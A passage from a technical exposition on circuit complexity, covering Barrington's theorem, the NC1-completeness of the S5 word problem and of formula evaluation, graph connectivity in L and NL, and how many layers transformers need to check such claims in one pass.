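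The entries must stay in order, but grouping them differently doesn't change the product, so (g₁g₂)(g₃g₄) is the same permutation as ((g₁g₂)g₃)g₄. A circuit can therefore multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Eight entries take three rounds, and a million take twenty. Each multiplication is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows, which a circuit of two-input gates can do in fixed depth. The total depth is proportional to log n and the circuit needs only n − 1 multiplications, so the word problem of S5 is in NC1.

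Each intermediate result in this tree describes what one stretch of the log would do to any starting order of the boxes. The circuit can therefore multiply entries 501 and 502 without first computing the order after entry 500, and combine the stretches afterwards. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to simulate any finite-state machine with a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with the input length. The transformer needs vectors of length proportional to the number of states, and feedforward networks of width proportional to the square of that number.

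Circuits with many inputs per gate can use somewhat fewer rounds. A table of polynomial size can multiply about log n entries at once, so each round divides the number of entries by about log n instead of 2. A million entries then take five rounds, though the tables would be far too large to build. The number of rounds still grows with n, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

### Barrington's theorem

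Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, uses lists of instructions, each of which reads one variable and contributes one permutation if the variable is 1 and another if it is 0. Once the variables have values, the list becomes a log of permutations with a definite product. Barrington proves that every Boolean formula of depth d has a list of at most $4^d$ instructions whose product is the identity if the formula is false and a fixed 5-cycle if it is true. Depth here is the maximum number of ANDs and ORs nested inside one another, and NOTs do not add to it.

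The proof builds the list from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. A single variable x needs one instruction, which contributes the cycle (1 2 3 4 5) if x = 1 and the identity if x = 0.

Any 5-cycle can stand for "true", because renumbering the places can turn any 5-cycle into any other. For example, exchanging the numbers 2 and 3, and also 4 and 5, turns (1 3 2 5 4) into (1 2 3 4 5). Applying the same renumbering to every instruction in a list renumbers the product in the same way. The identity doesn't change, so it still stands for "false", and the list stays the same length.

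For NOT, we start with a list whose product is σ⁻¹ if the formula φ is true, and we multiply both permutations in its last instruction by σ. The product is now σ⁻¹σ, the identity, if φ is true, and σ if φ is false, so the list computes ¬φ with no change in length.

AND uses the log from the worked example. Let φ and ψ be two formulas that already have lists. Write down a list for φ with target a, one for ψ with target b, one for φ with target a⁻¹, and one for ψ with target b⁻¹. Hansen and Jensen (2010), in *Barrington's Theorem*, check the result case by case, with e for the identity:

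| φ | ψ | 1st list | 2nd list | 3rd list | 4th list | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | e | e | e | e | e |
| 1 | 0 | a | e | a⁻¹ | e | e |
| 0 | 1 | e | b | e | b⁻¹ | e |
| 1 | 1 | a | b | a⁻¹ | b⁻¹ | (1 3 2 5 4) |

If only one of the two formulas is true, its permutation is multiplied directly by its inverse, and the two cancel. If both are true, the other permutation separates them and prevents the cancellation. The product a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹ is called the *commutator* of a and b. The proof works because two 5-cycles can have a commutator that is also a 5-cycle, which can be turned into the 5-cycle required at the next level by renumbering the elements. OR can be built from AND and NOT, since φ ∨ ψ is ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).

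The formula (x ∧ y) ∧ z shows two levels together. Its list has ten instructions, each of which contributes the identity if its variable is 0:

| Instruction | Reads | Contributes if 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (1 3 2 5 4) |
| 2 | y | (1 2 4 5 3) |
| 3 | x | (1 4 5 2 3) |
| 4 | y | (1 3 5 4 2) |
| 5 | z | (1 3 5 4 2) |
| 6 | x | (1 4 5 2 3) |
| 7 | y | (1 5 3 2 4) |
| 8 | x | (1 3 2 5 4) |
| 9 | y | (1 4 2 3 5) |
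| 10 | z | (1 2 4 5 3) |

If x and y are both 1, instructions 1 to 4 multiply to a, and instructions 6 to 9 multiply to a⁻¹. If either is 0, both groups give the identity. If z is 1, instructions 5 and 10 give b and b⁻¹. The whole list therefore gives (1 3 2 5 4) when all three variables are 1, and the identity in the other seven cases.

### How long the list gets

Each AND or OR uses two lists for each of its two operands. If lists for formulas of depth d − 1 have at most $4^{d-1}$ instructions, lists for depth d have at most $4 \cdot 4^{d-1} = 4^d$. That is 4 for depth 1, 16 for depth 2 and 64 for depth 3. For depth $\log_2 n$ the bound is

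$$4^{\log_2 n} = n^2,$$

or about a million instructions for n = 1,024. An NC1 circuit may have depth $c \log_2 n$ for any constant c, and its list has at most $n^{2c}$ instructions, which is still polynomial. For a balanced formula of size s, the construction gives a list of length about s². Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, reduced this to about s^1.81.

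Majority has formulas of logarithmic depth, so by the theorem a polynomial-length list of instructions and five boxes are enough to compute it. This was a surprise, because Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured in 1983 that no list of polynomial length could do so with a fixed amount of memory. Barrington illustrates the earlier intuition with a chimpanzee that follows written instructions perfectly but can store only one symbol from a small, fixed vocabulary. To find out whether most of n squares are black, the chimpanzee would seem to have to count them, but it has nowhere to store the count.

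### Why the word problem is complete for NC1

Any problem in NC1 has a circuit of logarithmic depth for each input length n. Giving each gate its own copy of everything it uses turns the circuit into a formula of the same depth, and Barrington's construction turns that formula into a list of instructions that depends on n but not on the input x. To translate x into a log, one reads a single bit of x for each instruction and writes down one of two permutations. Bartholdi, Figelius and colleagues (2019), in *ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems*, remark that no reduction could be simpler, since each bit of the output depends on only one bit of the input.

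The variable an instruction reads is also easy to work out from the instruction's number. Suppose the formula has depth 3 and dummy instructions bring the list to 64 entries, numbered from 0. In base 4, each number has three digits, which give a route through the formula. At each step, 0 or 2 leads to the left operand and 1 or 3 to the right. Instruction 27 is 123 in base 4, so its route goes right, left, then right. Because the layout is regular, Barrington can also prove the theorem for uniform circuit families.

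As with formulas, a TC0 circuit family for the word problem of S5 would therefore place every NC1 problem in TC0. The theorem's journal version is *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1* (1989).

Some restricted versions of the task are just as hard, because the translation produces only a narrow range of logs. Every 5-cycle is even, and renumbering or multiplying even permutations gives even permutations, so all the entries come from A5. The word problem for A5 is also NC1-complete. On such logs, the parity check from the previous section catches a wrong claim only if the claimed permutation is odd.

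The boxes also end up in one of only two orders, the original or the one that (1 3 2 5 4) produces. Knowing this in advance would not make the grader's task any easier. Asking about only one box would not help either, because the box that starts in place 1 ends in place 1 if the formula is false and in place 3 if it is true. *Barrington's Theorem* (Viola and Zhou, 2009) uses this in its version of the proof, which follows a single starting point through the list.

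Checking the log also remains NC1-complete when every entry is one of just two moves, swapping the first two boxes or moving the last box to the front. Together these moves generate all 120 permutations, and each permutation can be written as a sequence of them, with the same fixed length for all 120. Replacing every entry by its sequence makes the log longer by only a constant factor.

### Where a solvable group fails

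Each level of AND in Barrington's construction needs a target permutation that is a commutator of targets from the level below. Commutators measure how much the order matters, as in the test at the end of the previous section. With permutations of four items, only the identity is left after three rounds of commutators. The identity already means "false", so after three levels of AND the construction has no separate output for "true". The same happens in every solvable group after some fixed number of levels, but NC1 needs a number of levels that grows with n.

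This shows only that the construction fails with four boxes, and another construction might succeed. Barrington proved that a list of permutations of three items can compute the AND of n variables, but only if its length grows exponentially with n. The thesis leaves the case of four items open. The question hardly matters for a grader, because tracking three or four boxes is in TC0.

Any non-solvable group can replace S5. Such a group contains a subgroup whose commutators generate the whole subgroup. If the subgroup has g elements, each of them is a product of at most g commutators. A level of AND may then need up to 4g lists instead of four, so the total length is at most $(4g)^d$. For g = 60 and depth $\log_2 n$, this is about n^7.9, which is still polynomial. *A Note on Barrington's Theorem* shows that the factor remains 4 if the group contains two elements that are conjugate (equal up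 to a renumbering by a member of the group) both to each other and to their commutator.

Liu and colleagues use Barrington's theorem to prove a limit for finite-state machines with a non-solvable group. Unless TC0 = NC1, a constant-depth transformer with width polynomial in the input length n and O(log n)-bit numbers cannot simulate such a machine on arbitrarily long inputs. The result rules out only constant depth and leaves open how slowly the depth can grow with n.

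The smallest machine of this kind has five states, and its input symbols permute them by the elements of A5. A5 has 60 elements and is the only non-solvable group with fewer than 120. Small groups of reversible rules are therefore usually solvable, but larger ones may not be. One of the machines Liu and colleagues picture is a Rubik's Cube, with 54 stickers and six face turns. Some sequences of turns cycle three corner pieces and leave the rest of the cube unchanged, so the turns can produce every even permutation of the eight corners. The cube's group is therefore non-solvable, and deciding whether a long list of turns returns a solved cube to its solved state is complete for NC1, even though the cube's size is fixed.

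### Evaluating a formula

How hard a formula is to evaluate depends on when it becomes known. If a rubric combines six yes-or-no findings by one fixed formula, the grader only has to look up the result in a 64-row table.

If a formula for each n is fixed in advance and only the values of its n variables arrive as input, the circuit's designer can take as long as necessary to prepare the formula. Spira showed in 1971 that any formula of size s has an equivalent one of depth O(log s) and size O(s²). When the original formulas have polynomial size, the equivalent ones are circuits of logarithmic depth, so the task is in NC1 if a simple algorithm produces them. Depending on the formulas, the task may be much easier (the AND of n variables takes one AC0 gate) or as hard as anything in NC1, since every problem in NC1 comes from such a family of formulas.

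In the *Boolean formula value problem*, the input is the formula itself, with constants in place of the variables, and the task is to decide whether it is true. The circuit must therefore do the rebalancing as well. Direct methods of rebalancing took depth proportional to log² n, according to Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990) in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*. Work in the mid-1980s reduced this to log n · log log n. For a formula of a million symbols, these expressions are about 400 and 86, while log n is about 20. In *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME*, Buss (1987) reduced the depth to log n for formulas of every shape and proved that the problem is complete for NC1.

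ALOGTIME, or alternating logarithmic time, is another name for uniform NC1. The class can be defined by games between two players. The players take turns writing down bits, O(log n) in total, and a simple machine then decides who has won in O(log n) steps, using the record and one symbol of the input. A problem is in the class if there is such a game in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

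Buss, Cook and colleagues present a simplified version of Buss's game between a Pebbler and a Challenger. The Pebbler asserts that the whole formula is true, then picks a subformula near the middle and asserts a value for it. The Challenger disputes one of the two assertions. If the Challenger disputes the subformula's value, the players continue inside the subformula. Otherwise they continue with the rest of the formula, with the subformula replaced by its asserted value. With a good choice of subformula, either move removes at least a third of what was in dispute, so O(log n) rounds are enough to reach a piece the machine can check directly. If the formula is true, a Pebbler who always tells the truth wins. If it is false, at least one assertion in every round is wrong, and a Challenger who keeps disputing wrong assertions wins.

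In this form the game is too slow. Naming a position takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 for a formula of a million symbols, so O(log n) rounds take O(log² n) bits. To shorten the record, we rewrite the formula so that each operator comes after its operands and the longer operand comes first. Each round then has at most four candidate positions, which can be determined from an interval of the text that halves every round. Ten bits are enough to record a round, and there are at most log₂ n + 1 rounds, so the record for a million symbols has about 210 bits. Rewriting the formula requires only counting.

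The proof that the problem is also NC1-hard goes in the opposite direction, turning a game into a formula. The formula has an OR wherever the first player moves, an AND wherever the second does, and the final verdicts at the ends of the branches. It is true exactly when the first player can force a win. Buss and colleagues construct formulas in which both operands of every operator have the same depth, so evaluating even perfectly balanced formulas is NC1-complete.

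The most lopsided formulas, by contrast, are easy. In 1 ∧ (0 ∨ (1 ∧ (0 ∨ …))), each operator combines a constant with everything inside it. Working outwards, "1 ∧" and "0 ∨" leave the value unchanged, "0 ∧" sets it to 0, and "1 ∨" sets it to 1. This is the flip-flop from the previous section, and the value depends only on the outermost operator that sets it. If the chain also contains NOTs, the circuit has to count those outside that operator, which a TC0 circuit can do. A grader can therefore handle a thousand nested brackets of this kind, and the limit applies to formulas that branch at every level.

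Constant depth, rather than memory, is the obstacle in both evaluating balanced formulas and tracking five boxes. Buss (1993) shows in *Algorithms for Boolean formula evaluation and for tree-contraction* that someone who reads a balanced formula of ANDs and ORs once, from left to right, can evaluate it with O(log log n) bits of memory. Once the left half of an AND has a value, either the result is already 0 or it equals the value of the right half. The reader only has to keep track of the bracket depth, which is at most about 20 in a formula of a million symbols. Someone who tracks five boxes by reading the log entry by entry needs to remember only seven bits.

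Evaluating nested arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. If the values are 0 and 1, then x ∧ y is x × y, ¬x is 1 − x, and x ∨ y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Any Boolean formula therefore becomes an arithmetic expression of about the same length, whose value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. A one-pass grader can add or multiply a flat list of numbers, but it cannot check the claimed value of every nested expression unless TC0 = NC1. If an expression may also reuse earlier results, it becomes a circuit, and evaluating circuits is complete for P.

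### Permutations of a growing set

Now suppose that the number of boxes grows with the length of the log, so a submission has n permutations of n items. Multiplying in pairs still takes log n rounds, but each round needs a deeper circuit. To find where gh sends item 7, a circuit looks up where g sends it and then uses that place to select one of the n entries of h. With two-input gates, this selection takes depth log n, so the whole tree has depth log² n, which is too deep for NC1.

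The problem is in L, as noted in the previous section, and Cook and McKenzie (1987) prove in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space* that it is also complete for L. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, and each has a single successor. If each configuration includes the time, no computation can return to an earlier one, so the arrows from configurations to their successors form a collection of trees. If one removes any arrow leaving the accepting configuration, the machine accepts exactly when the starting and accepting configurations lie in the same tree.

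Permutations can describe a walk around a tree. Each link has two labels, one for each end. The permutation π replaces each label with the next one at the same point, in a fixed rotation, and σ replaces it with the label at the other end of its link. The product πσ therefore means "turn to the next link here and cross it", like walking through a maze with one hand on the wall. In one of Cook and McKenzie's examples, with letters changed, the points are P, Q, R, S and T, and the links are PQ, QR, QT and RS. Starting from P, repeated use of πσ visits Q, R, S, R, Q, T and Q, and then returns to P. The walk passes through all eight labels and stays within the tree. Whether the machine accepts therefore depends on whether a long log of the form πσπσ… ever takes a particular item to a particular place.

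Cook and McKenzie check separately, for each possible length of the walk, whether it reaches the goal. Immerman and Landau attach a long path to the goal, so one list of permutations of fixed length is enough to decide. Cook and McKenzie also allow any NC1 computation in the translation, which is too strong for a conclusion about TC0. Immerman and Landau use much weaker reductions, so a TC0 circuit family for composing permutations of growing size would imply TC0 = L.

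When the number of items can grow, the difficulty of a check can depend on the notation. One example is checking a claim about where one card lies after a shuffle of n cards is repeated m times. This task is complete for L if the submission gives the shuffle as a list of places (card 1 goes to place 8, card 2 to place 3, and so on), but it is in NC1 if the submission gives the shuffle as a set of loops, because the card moves m steps round its own loop. The difficulty lies in finding the loops. Cook and McKenzie prove that even deciding whether a permutation given as a list of places forms a single loop is complete for L. With five items, a lookup table converts one notation into the other, so the choice of notation doesn't affect the difficulty.

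### What follows for a one-pass grader

A one-pass grader given only a log of permutations and their claimed product, or only a formula and its claimed truth value, is doing a claim-only check of an NC1-complete problem. Unless TC0 = NC1, there are infinitely many input lengths at which it misjudges at least one submission. For permutations of a growing set, the same conclusion needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ L.

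The errors may begin only at lengths that don't occur in practice. Twenty rounds of pairwise multiplication are enough for a million entries, and in the construction by Liu and colleagues, the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A model with a hundred layers may well have enough depth for any log of five boxes that fits into its input. Whether models learn the pairwise method in training is an empirical question, and no fixed number of layers is enough for this method to handle logs of every length.

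The conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1 remains unproved. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on an NC1-complete line-tracing task, and still relies on this conjecture to separate the two methods it compares for models in TC0.

If TC0 equaled NC1, circuits of some fixed depth D would solve the word problem of S5. Every problem in NC1 translates into that word problem, with each bit of the translation depending on one input bit, so circuits of about depth D would solve them all. A threshold circuit with a thousand layers would have a polynomial-size equivalent with about D layers. Some padded transformer could check every claim about five boxes, and others could check the value of any Boolean formula or follow any given finite-state machine.

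The equality would not make such graders practical. The circuits might have n^50 gates, and training might not find them. In experiments by He and colleagues on a solvable group, training failed to find the known constant-depth circuits. A single pass still could not check the product of permutations of a growing set unless TC0 also equaled L.

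## Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected

A log of five boxes also describes a *graph*, which is a set of points (*vertices*) with links between some pairs of them. The graph has a column of five vertices for the starting order and another column for each entry, with one vertex per place on the shelf. Each entry links every place in one column to the place in the next column where the entry sends the box. The box that starts in place 1 ends in place 3 exactly when the links lead from place 1 in the first column to place 3 in the last. Following links is therefore as hard as anything in NC1, even when the graph is only five vertices wide. Graphs of any shape lead to the larger classes L and NL.

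The *connectivity problem* asks, given a graph and two of its vertices, s and t, whether a path of links leads from s to t. In the *undirected* version, every link works both ways. In the *directed* version, links are one-way, like dependencies between software packages or data flow between variables. If the only links are a → c and b → c, then a and b are connected in the undirected version, but neither can reach the other in the directed version.

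A submission can list the links or give an n × n table with a 1 for each linked pair. The choice between these two does not affect the difficulty, because a constant-depth circuit can convert the list into the table by computing each entry as an OR over the list, but other formats can change it. In *Lost in Tokenization*, Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study the task of detecting a walk of exactly k steps that returns to its start. The model only has to look up the answer if the input gives, for each vertex, the probability that a random walk from it is back at its start after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. If the input is the table of links, the task contains the word problem of S5, which they show using a version of the column graph above. They state that the required depth is at least log k, but their assumption, TC0 ≠ NC1, supports only the weaker conclusion that no fixed depth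 is enough for every k.

### Two-way links

Undirected connectivity is at least as hard as every problem in L. Cook and McKenzie's construction turns any such problem into the question of whether a machine's starting and accepting configurations lie in the same tree of an undirected graph. Whether two configurations are linked depends on at most one bit of the machine's input, so a constant-depth circuit can write out the whole graph.

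A related task is difficult even on a very simple graph. The edges form a single directed line, but the input lists them in scrambled order, such as 17 → 4, 9 → 17, 4 → 23. Etessami proved that deciding which of two given vertices comes first is complete for L. *Hardness Results for Isomorphism and Automorphism of Bounded Valence Graphs* uses this result as its starting point.

Showing that undirected connectivity belongs to L took much longer. The usual search algorithms mark every vertex they have visited, which takes n bits of memory. Aleliunas and colleagues found in 1979 that a random walk avoids this. By following a random link at each step, it visits every vertex of a connected undirected graph within a polynomial number of steps, and it stores only the current vertex and a step counter. Without randomness, the best methods needed memory proportional to log² n in 1970, then log^(3/2)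 n, then log^(4/3) n. For a million vertices, these come to about 400, 89 and 54, while log n is about 20.

*Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space* (Reingold, 2004) gives an algorithm for undirected graphs that uses O(log n) memory. The algorithm turns each connected component of the graph into an *expander* and then searches it. An expander is a graph with few links per vertex in which any two vertices are at most O(log n) links apart. If each vertex has 16 links, for example, the number of paths of that length is polynomial in n, so a machine can try them all one after another in logarithmic memory.

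To turn each connected part of the input into an expander, Reingold repeats two operations. One adds a link for every path of some constant length, which brings vertices closer together but multiplies the links at each vertex. The other replaces each vertex with a small cluster, a copy of one fixed expander, and shares the links among the cluster's members. This brings the number of links per vertex back down and preserves most of the gain. O(log n) phases are enough. The machine never stores the improved graph. It recomputes each link from the graph of the phase before, and each phase adds only a constant amount of memory because the machine can reuse the space. (OpenAI's proof that L = RL now gives the same result directly from the random walk.)

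### One-way links

With one-way links, the random walk can take far too long. Suppose 21 vertices form a line, and each one except the last has one link forward and one link back to the start. The walker must choose the forward link 20 times in a row to reach the end, which takes about two million steps on average.

A machine that can guess decides directed connectivity by guessing each next vertex, checking that the link exists, and stopping after n steps, so the problem is in NL. It is also complete for NL. Each configuration of a guessing machine may have several successors, and the machine accepts exactly when some path of arrows leads from the starting configuration to the accepting one. The direction of the arrows matters because two configurations can have arrows to the same successor. A path that ignored direction would connect them, even if no computation leads from one to the other.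 Ignoring direction is harmless for a machine that doesn't guess, because every configuration in a tree leads to the same final one.

Under the definition of NL, one sequence of correct guesses is enough to show that a path exists, but no single sequence of this kind shows that there is none. Most researchers therefore expected it to be harder to show that no path exists. In 1987 Immerman and Szelepcsényi independently proved that it is not. Immerman's *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complementation* states the result for machines in general, while *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complement*, a set of University of Washington course notes, gives a graph version close to Szelepcsényi's.

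The proof counts reachable vertices. Suppose the machine knows that exactly c vertices are reachable from s. It goes through all vertices except t, guesses which ones are reachable, and verifies each such guess by guessing a path from s. If it finds c reachable vertices, then t is not reachable, because those c vertices are all the reachable ones. A wrong guess only makes the attempt fail and never leads the machine to report "no path" when a path exists.

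To compute c, the machine counts the vertices within 0 links of s, then within 1, within 2 and so on. The first count is 1, for s itself. Given the count for i links, the machine decides for each vertex v whether it lies within i + 1. If so, it guesses a path. If not, it must show that no vertex with a link to v lies within i links, which it can do by the same counting argument, using the count for i. For the links s → a, a → b and t → b, the counts are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The machine then finds paths to s, a and b, which are all three reachable vertices, so t is unreachable. It stores two counts and a few vertex names at a time.

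Checking that a path exists and checking that none exists are equally hard for a one-pass grader, because a circuit can reverse its output with one NOT gate. The Immerman–Szelepcsényi theorem adds that "there is no path" is itself complete for NL, so every problem in NL reduces to confirming that one point is unreachable from another.

The two completeness results imply that, if TC0 ≠ L, a one-pass grader will misjudge some submission at infinitely many input lengths when it is given only an undirected graph and a bare claim about whether s and t are connected. For directed graphs, the same conclusion needs only the safer assumption that TC0 ≠ NL.

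### Doubling the reach

The limit concerns graphs that grow without bound. How fast the required depth grows depends on the method, and *repeated squaring* needs remarkably little. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i = j or a link leads from i to j. Each round then computes

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \bigvee_{k} \big(B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j)\big).$$

i reaches j if i reaches some midpoint k and k reaches j. If B_ℓ covers all paths of up to 2^ℓ links, the next round covers paths up to twice as long. The name comes from matrices, because each round multiplies the table of B_ℓ by itself, with OR in place of addition.

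Take eight vertices in a row, with links 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and so on up to 7 → 8:

| Rounds | Longest path covered | Vertices that 1 is known to reach | Entries true, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link | 1–2 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 links | 1–3 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 links | 1–5 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 links | 1–8 | 36 |

The last round connects 1 to 8 through vertex 4 or vertex 5, the only vertices within four links of both ends. Walking along the row one link at a time would take seven steps. In a graph with n vertices, a shortest path has at most n − 1 links, so about log₂ n rounds are enough, or 10 for 1,000 vertices and 20 for a million.

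A circuit does each round in two layers, with one AND gate for each triple (i, k, j) and one OR gate for each pair. Three rounds cover paths of up to eight links, however large the graph is. If every relevant path is guaranteed to have at most eight links, or any other fixed number, the check is in AC0, so the difficulty comes from long paths.

### How many layers a transformer needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn this method into a transformer. The input is the n × n table of links, with one token per entry, followed by n³ blank tokens and the names of s and t. The table's tokens store the values of B, and each blank is assigned one triple (i, k, j). The transformer uses 17 layers for preparation, mostly to work out which pair or triple each position stands for. Each round then takes two layers. In the first, the blank for (i, k, j) checks whether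 the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) are both true. In the second, the token for (i, j) checks whether this held for any k. A final layer reads the entry for (s, t).

The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Allowing for the rounding, a network of d layers therefore decides connectivity, directed or undirected, on every graph with at most

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

vertices. For 1,000 vertices the formula asks for 40 layers, and the construction itself uses 38. At 80 layers, which Llama 3.1 70B has, the formula allows about a billion vertices.

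The depth is modest, but a graph with 1,000 vertices needs 1,000³, or a billion, blank tokens as padding, in addition to the million tokens that hold the table. An attention head that compares all pairs of positions would make about 10^18 comparisons in each layer.

Real models therefore have enough layers to decide connectivity for graphs of ordinary size, although no fixed number of layers works for every n unless TC0 = NL. But the construction does not show that an existing model can decide connectivity, because real submissions don't include a billion blanks and training may not produce the right weights.

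Intermediate results can also be stored in longer vectors instead of blanks, as Ma and Sojoudi (2026) do in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Their transformer reads a plain list of directed links and predicts the next move of a search that explores one branch at a time and backs out of dead ends. Before each move, a model with k layers tests whether the target lies within 2^(k−3) links of each candidate vertex. By this formula, 13 layers can test distances of up to 1,024 without blanks, which is enough for any graph with 1,000 vertices. But the length of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The vectors also hold counts rather than single bits, and the proof requires O(log n) bits of precision with a constant that depends on the number of layers, so the saving at 13 layers may be smaller than it looks.

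### What training finds

Small trained models sometimes learn a doubling method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) analysed models trained on connectivity and found that each vertex's vector held information about the set of vertices reachable from it, and that successive layers merged these sets. The models still struggled on larger graphs, regardless of model size. Performance also depends on the kind of graph. The models in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but failed to generalise on graphs made of many separate chains.

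One reason transformers fail to learn an exact algorithm for connectivity is that some training graphs exceed what their depth can handle. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified transformer whose reach triples with every layer, so L layers cover distances of up to 3^L links. They prove that graphs within this range push training towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each vertex has. When they removed the graphs beyond the range from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

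In October 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues studied what happens when a model trained at one depth runs at a greater one (*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*). A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can change after training. Theirs has a single attention block, without softmax or a feedforward network, and works on undirected graphs. Row i of the input describes where a random walker starting at vertex i might be after one step, with at least an even chance that it is still at i. Each loop triples the number of steps. The model classifies two vertices as connected if their normalised score exceeds ½, and a graph counts as solved only if every pair is classified correctly.

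They trained the block with three loops on eight separate paths of four vertices each, then froze it and tested it on two separate paths of 16 vertices. With six loops it solved the test graph exactly. With fewer loops it missed real connections, and with more it eventually reported false connections between the two paths. Three loops, or 27 steps, are enough for the walker to get from one end of a 16-vertex path to the other, but it takes hundreds of steps to become about equally likely to be at any vertex on the path, and six loops give it 729.

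The upper limit comes from training. Three loops leave some error even on the short paths, and the block learns to reduce this error by mixing into each row a little of the uniform average over all vertices. Each further loop adds more mixing, until vertices in different parts of the graph have similar rows.

A larger experiment used graphs of 8,192 vertices, again made of separate paths. For each model, Yang and colleagues report the longest path length up to which it solved every length they tested:

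| Length of training paths | Solved up to, trained with 5 loops | Solved up to, with more training loops for longer paths |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 (5 loops) |
| 21 | 96 | 1,549 (6 loops) |
| 34 | 56 | 4,096 (7 loops) |
| 56 | 31 | 4,096 (8 loops) |
| 93 | 32 | 4,096 (9 loops) |

The tests stopped at 4,096, so the last three models may reach further. With five training loops, training on longer paths made the model worse, and the one trained on paths of 56 vertices could not solve paths of that length. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about examples beyond a model's range.

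The conditions in these experiments were favourable. Yang and colleagues chose the number of test loops for each model from the test results, and they trained on exact averages from a symmetric starting point, which reduces the block to four adjustable numbers. When they trained all 32,768 weights of a smaller model in the ordinary way, training with more loops did not always help, and from one starting point a model trained with eight loops failed to improve at all. The experiments show that a block can learn to extend its reach well beyond its training examples, but not that a language model reading a list of links in text would do the same.

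### What a supplied path or set proves

A submission claiming that t is reachable from s can include a path as evidence, so the grader doesn't have to decide reachability itself. The grader checks that the path starts at s and ends at t, and that the graph has an edge from each vertex on the path to the next. A constant-depth circuit can make all these comparisons at once, so the check is in AC0.

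A set of vertices can show that t is not reachable from s. The set must contain s but not t, and no link may lead from a vertex inside it to a vertex outside. Any path from s to t would have to leave the set along some link, which the last condition rules out. The grader tests every link separately, so this check is also in AC0.

Suppose the link 4 → 5 is missing from the row of eight vertices, and the claim is that 1 does not reach 8. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} proves this. The grader checks the six remaining links and finds three inside the set and three outside it, so no link leads out of the set.

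Such a set exists whenever the claim is true, because the vertices reachable from s always form one. It has at most n − 1 members, so it makes the submission only slightly longer. Immerman and Szelepcsényi needed their counting argument because a machine with logarithmic memory can't store the set. A grader doesn't need to store it, because it can read the set from the submission.

In an undirected graph, no link may join the set to the rest of the graph. In a directed graph, links may lead into the set. The set may also contain vertices that s doesn't reach, as long as it excludes t and no link leads out.

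A claim may still be true when the evidence offered for it fails its check. A proposed path with a missing link does not show that t is unreachable, since another path may exist, and a set with a link leading out does not show that t is reachable. The grader can reject the evidence in one pass, but it would have to solve the original problem to decide whether the claim is false.

A valid path of seven links from s to t proves only that the distance is at most seven. To prove that no shorter path exists, the submission can also number every vertex, with 0 for s and 7 for t, so that no link raises the number by more than 1. Every path from s to t then needs at least seven links, and the grader can check all the links in parallel.

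## Following program executions

The run of a program is also a path through a graph. Each vertex is a *configuration*: the line about to run and the current value of every variable. Each configuration links only to the configuration one step later, so determining what the program prints means finding where the path ends. The submission contains a program and an input rather than the graph itself, which may have five vertices, or too many for any computer to store.

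Determining what a program does on a given input is therefore several problems, whose difficulty depends on how much memory the program may use and how many steps it may run. In the table, n is the length of the submission, including the program and its input. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP contains those solvable in exponential time.

| Memory | Steps | Complete for | One pass fails if |
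|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of variables of fixed range | one run down a list of statements | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| a fixed number of counters or pointers of O(log n) bits | polynomially many | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| polynomially many bits | polynomially many | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| polynomially many bits | no limit | PSPACE | no assumption needed |
| no limit | at most t, with t in binary | EXP | no assumption needed |
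| no limit | no limit | (no algorithm exists) | no assumption needed |

### A few small variables

Suppose a program has three variables that each hold a digit from 0 to 9, so its memory has 1,000 possible states. A statement such as "y := x" or "if x = 3 then z := 0" gives a next state for each of these, so it can be written as a table with 1,000 rows. Two consecutive statements combine into one table of the same size. As with permutations, a circuit can combine n such tables in pairs, in about log₂ n rounds, so the problem is in NC1. The method works even though these tables, unlike permutations, can send two states to the same state.

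A single variable with five possible values is enough to make the problem NC1-complete. Let p be the place of one box on the shelf. Each log entry becomes a statement that replaces p with the place where that entry sends the box. The final value of p is the box's final place, which in Barrington's construction is enough to determine whether a formula is true. With only four values, every group that the statements can generate is solvable, so the check is in TC0.

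*The Transformation Logics* (2023) finds the same division for logic programs of fixed depth whose operators update a small state. Evaluating these programs is in AC0 if the operators are flip-flops. If solvable groups are added, evaluation is in AC0 extended with gates that count modulo a fixed number, which is still inside TC0. Adding a non-solvable group makes evaluation NC1-complete.

### Jumps, counters and pointers

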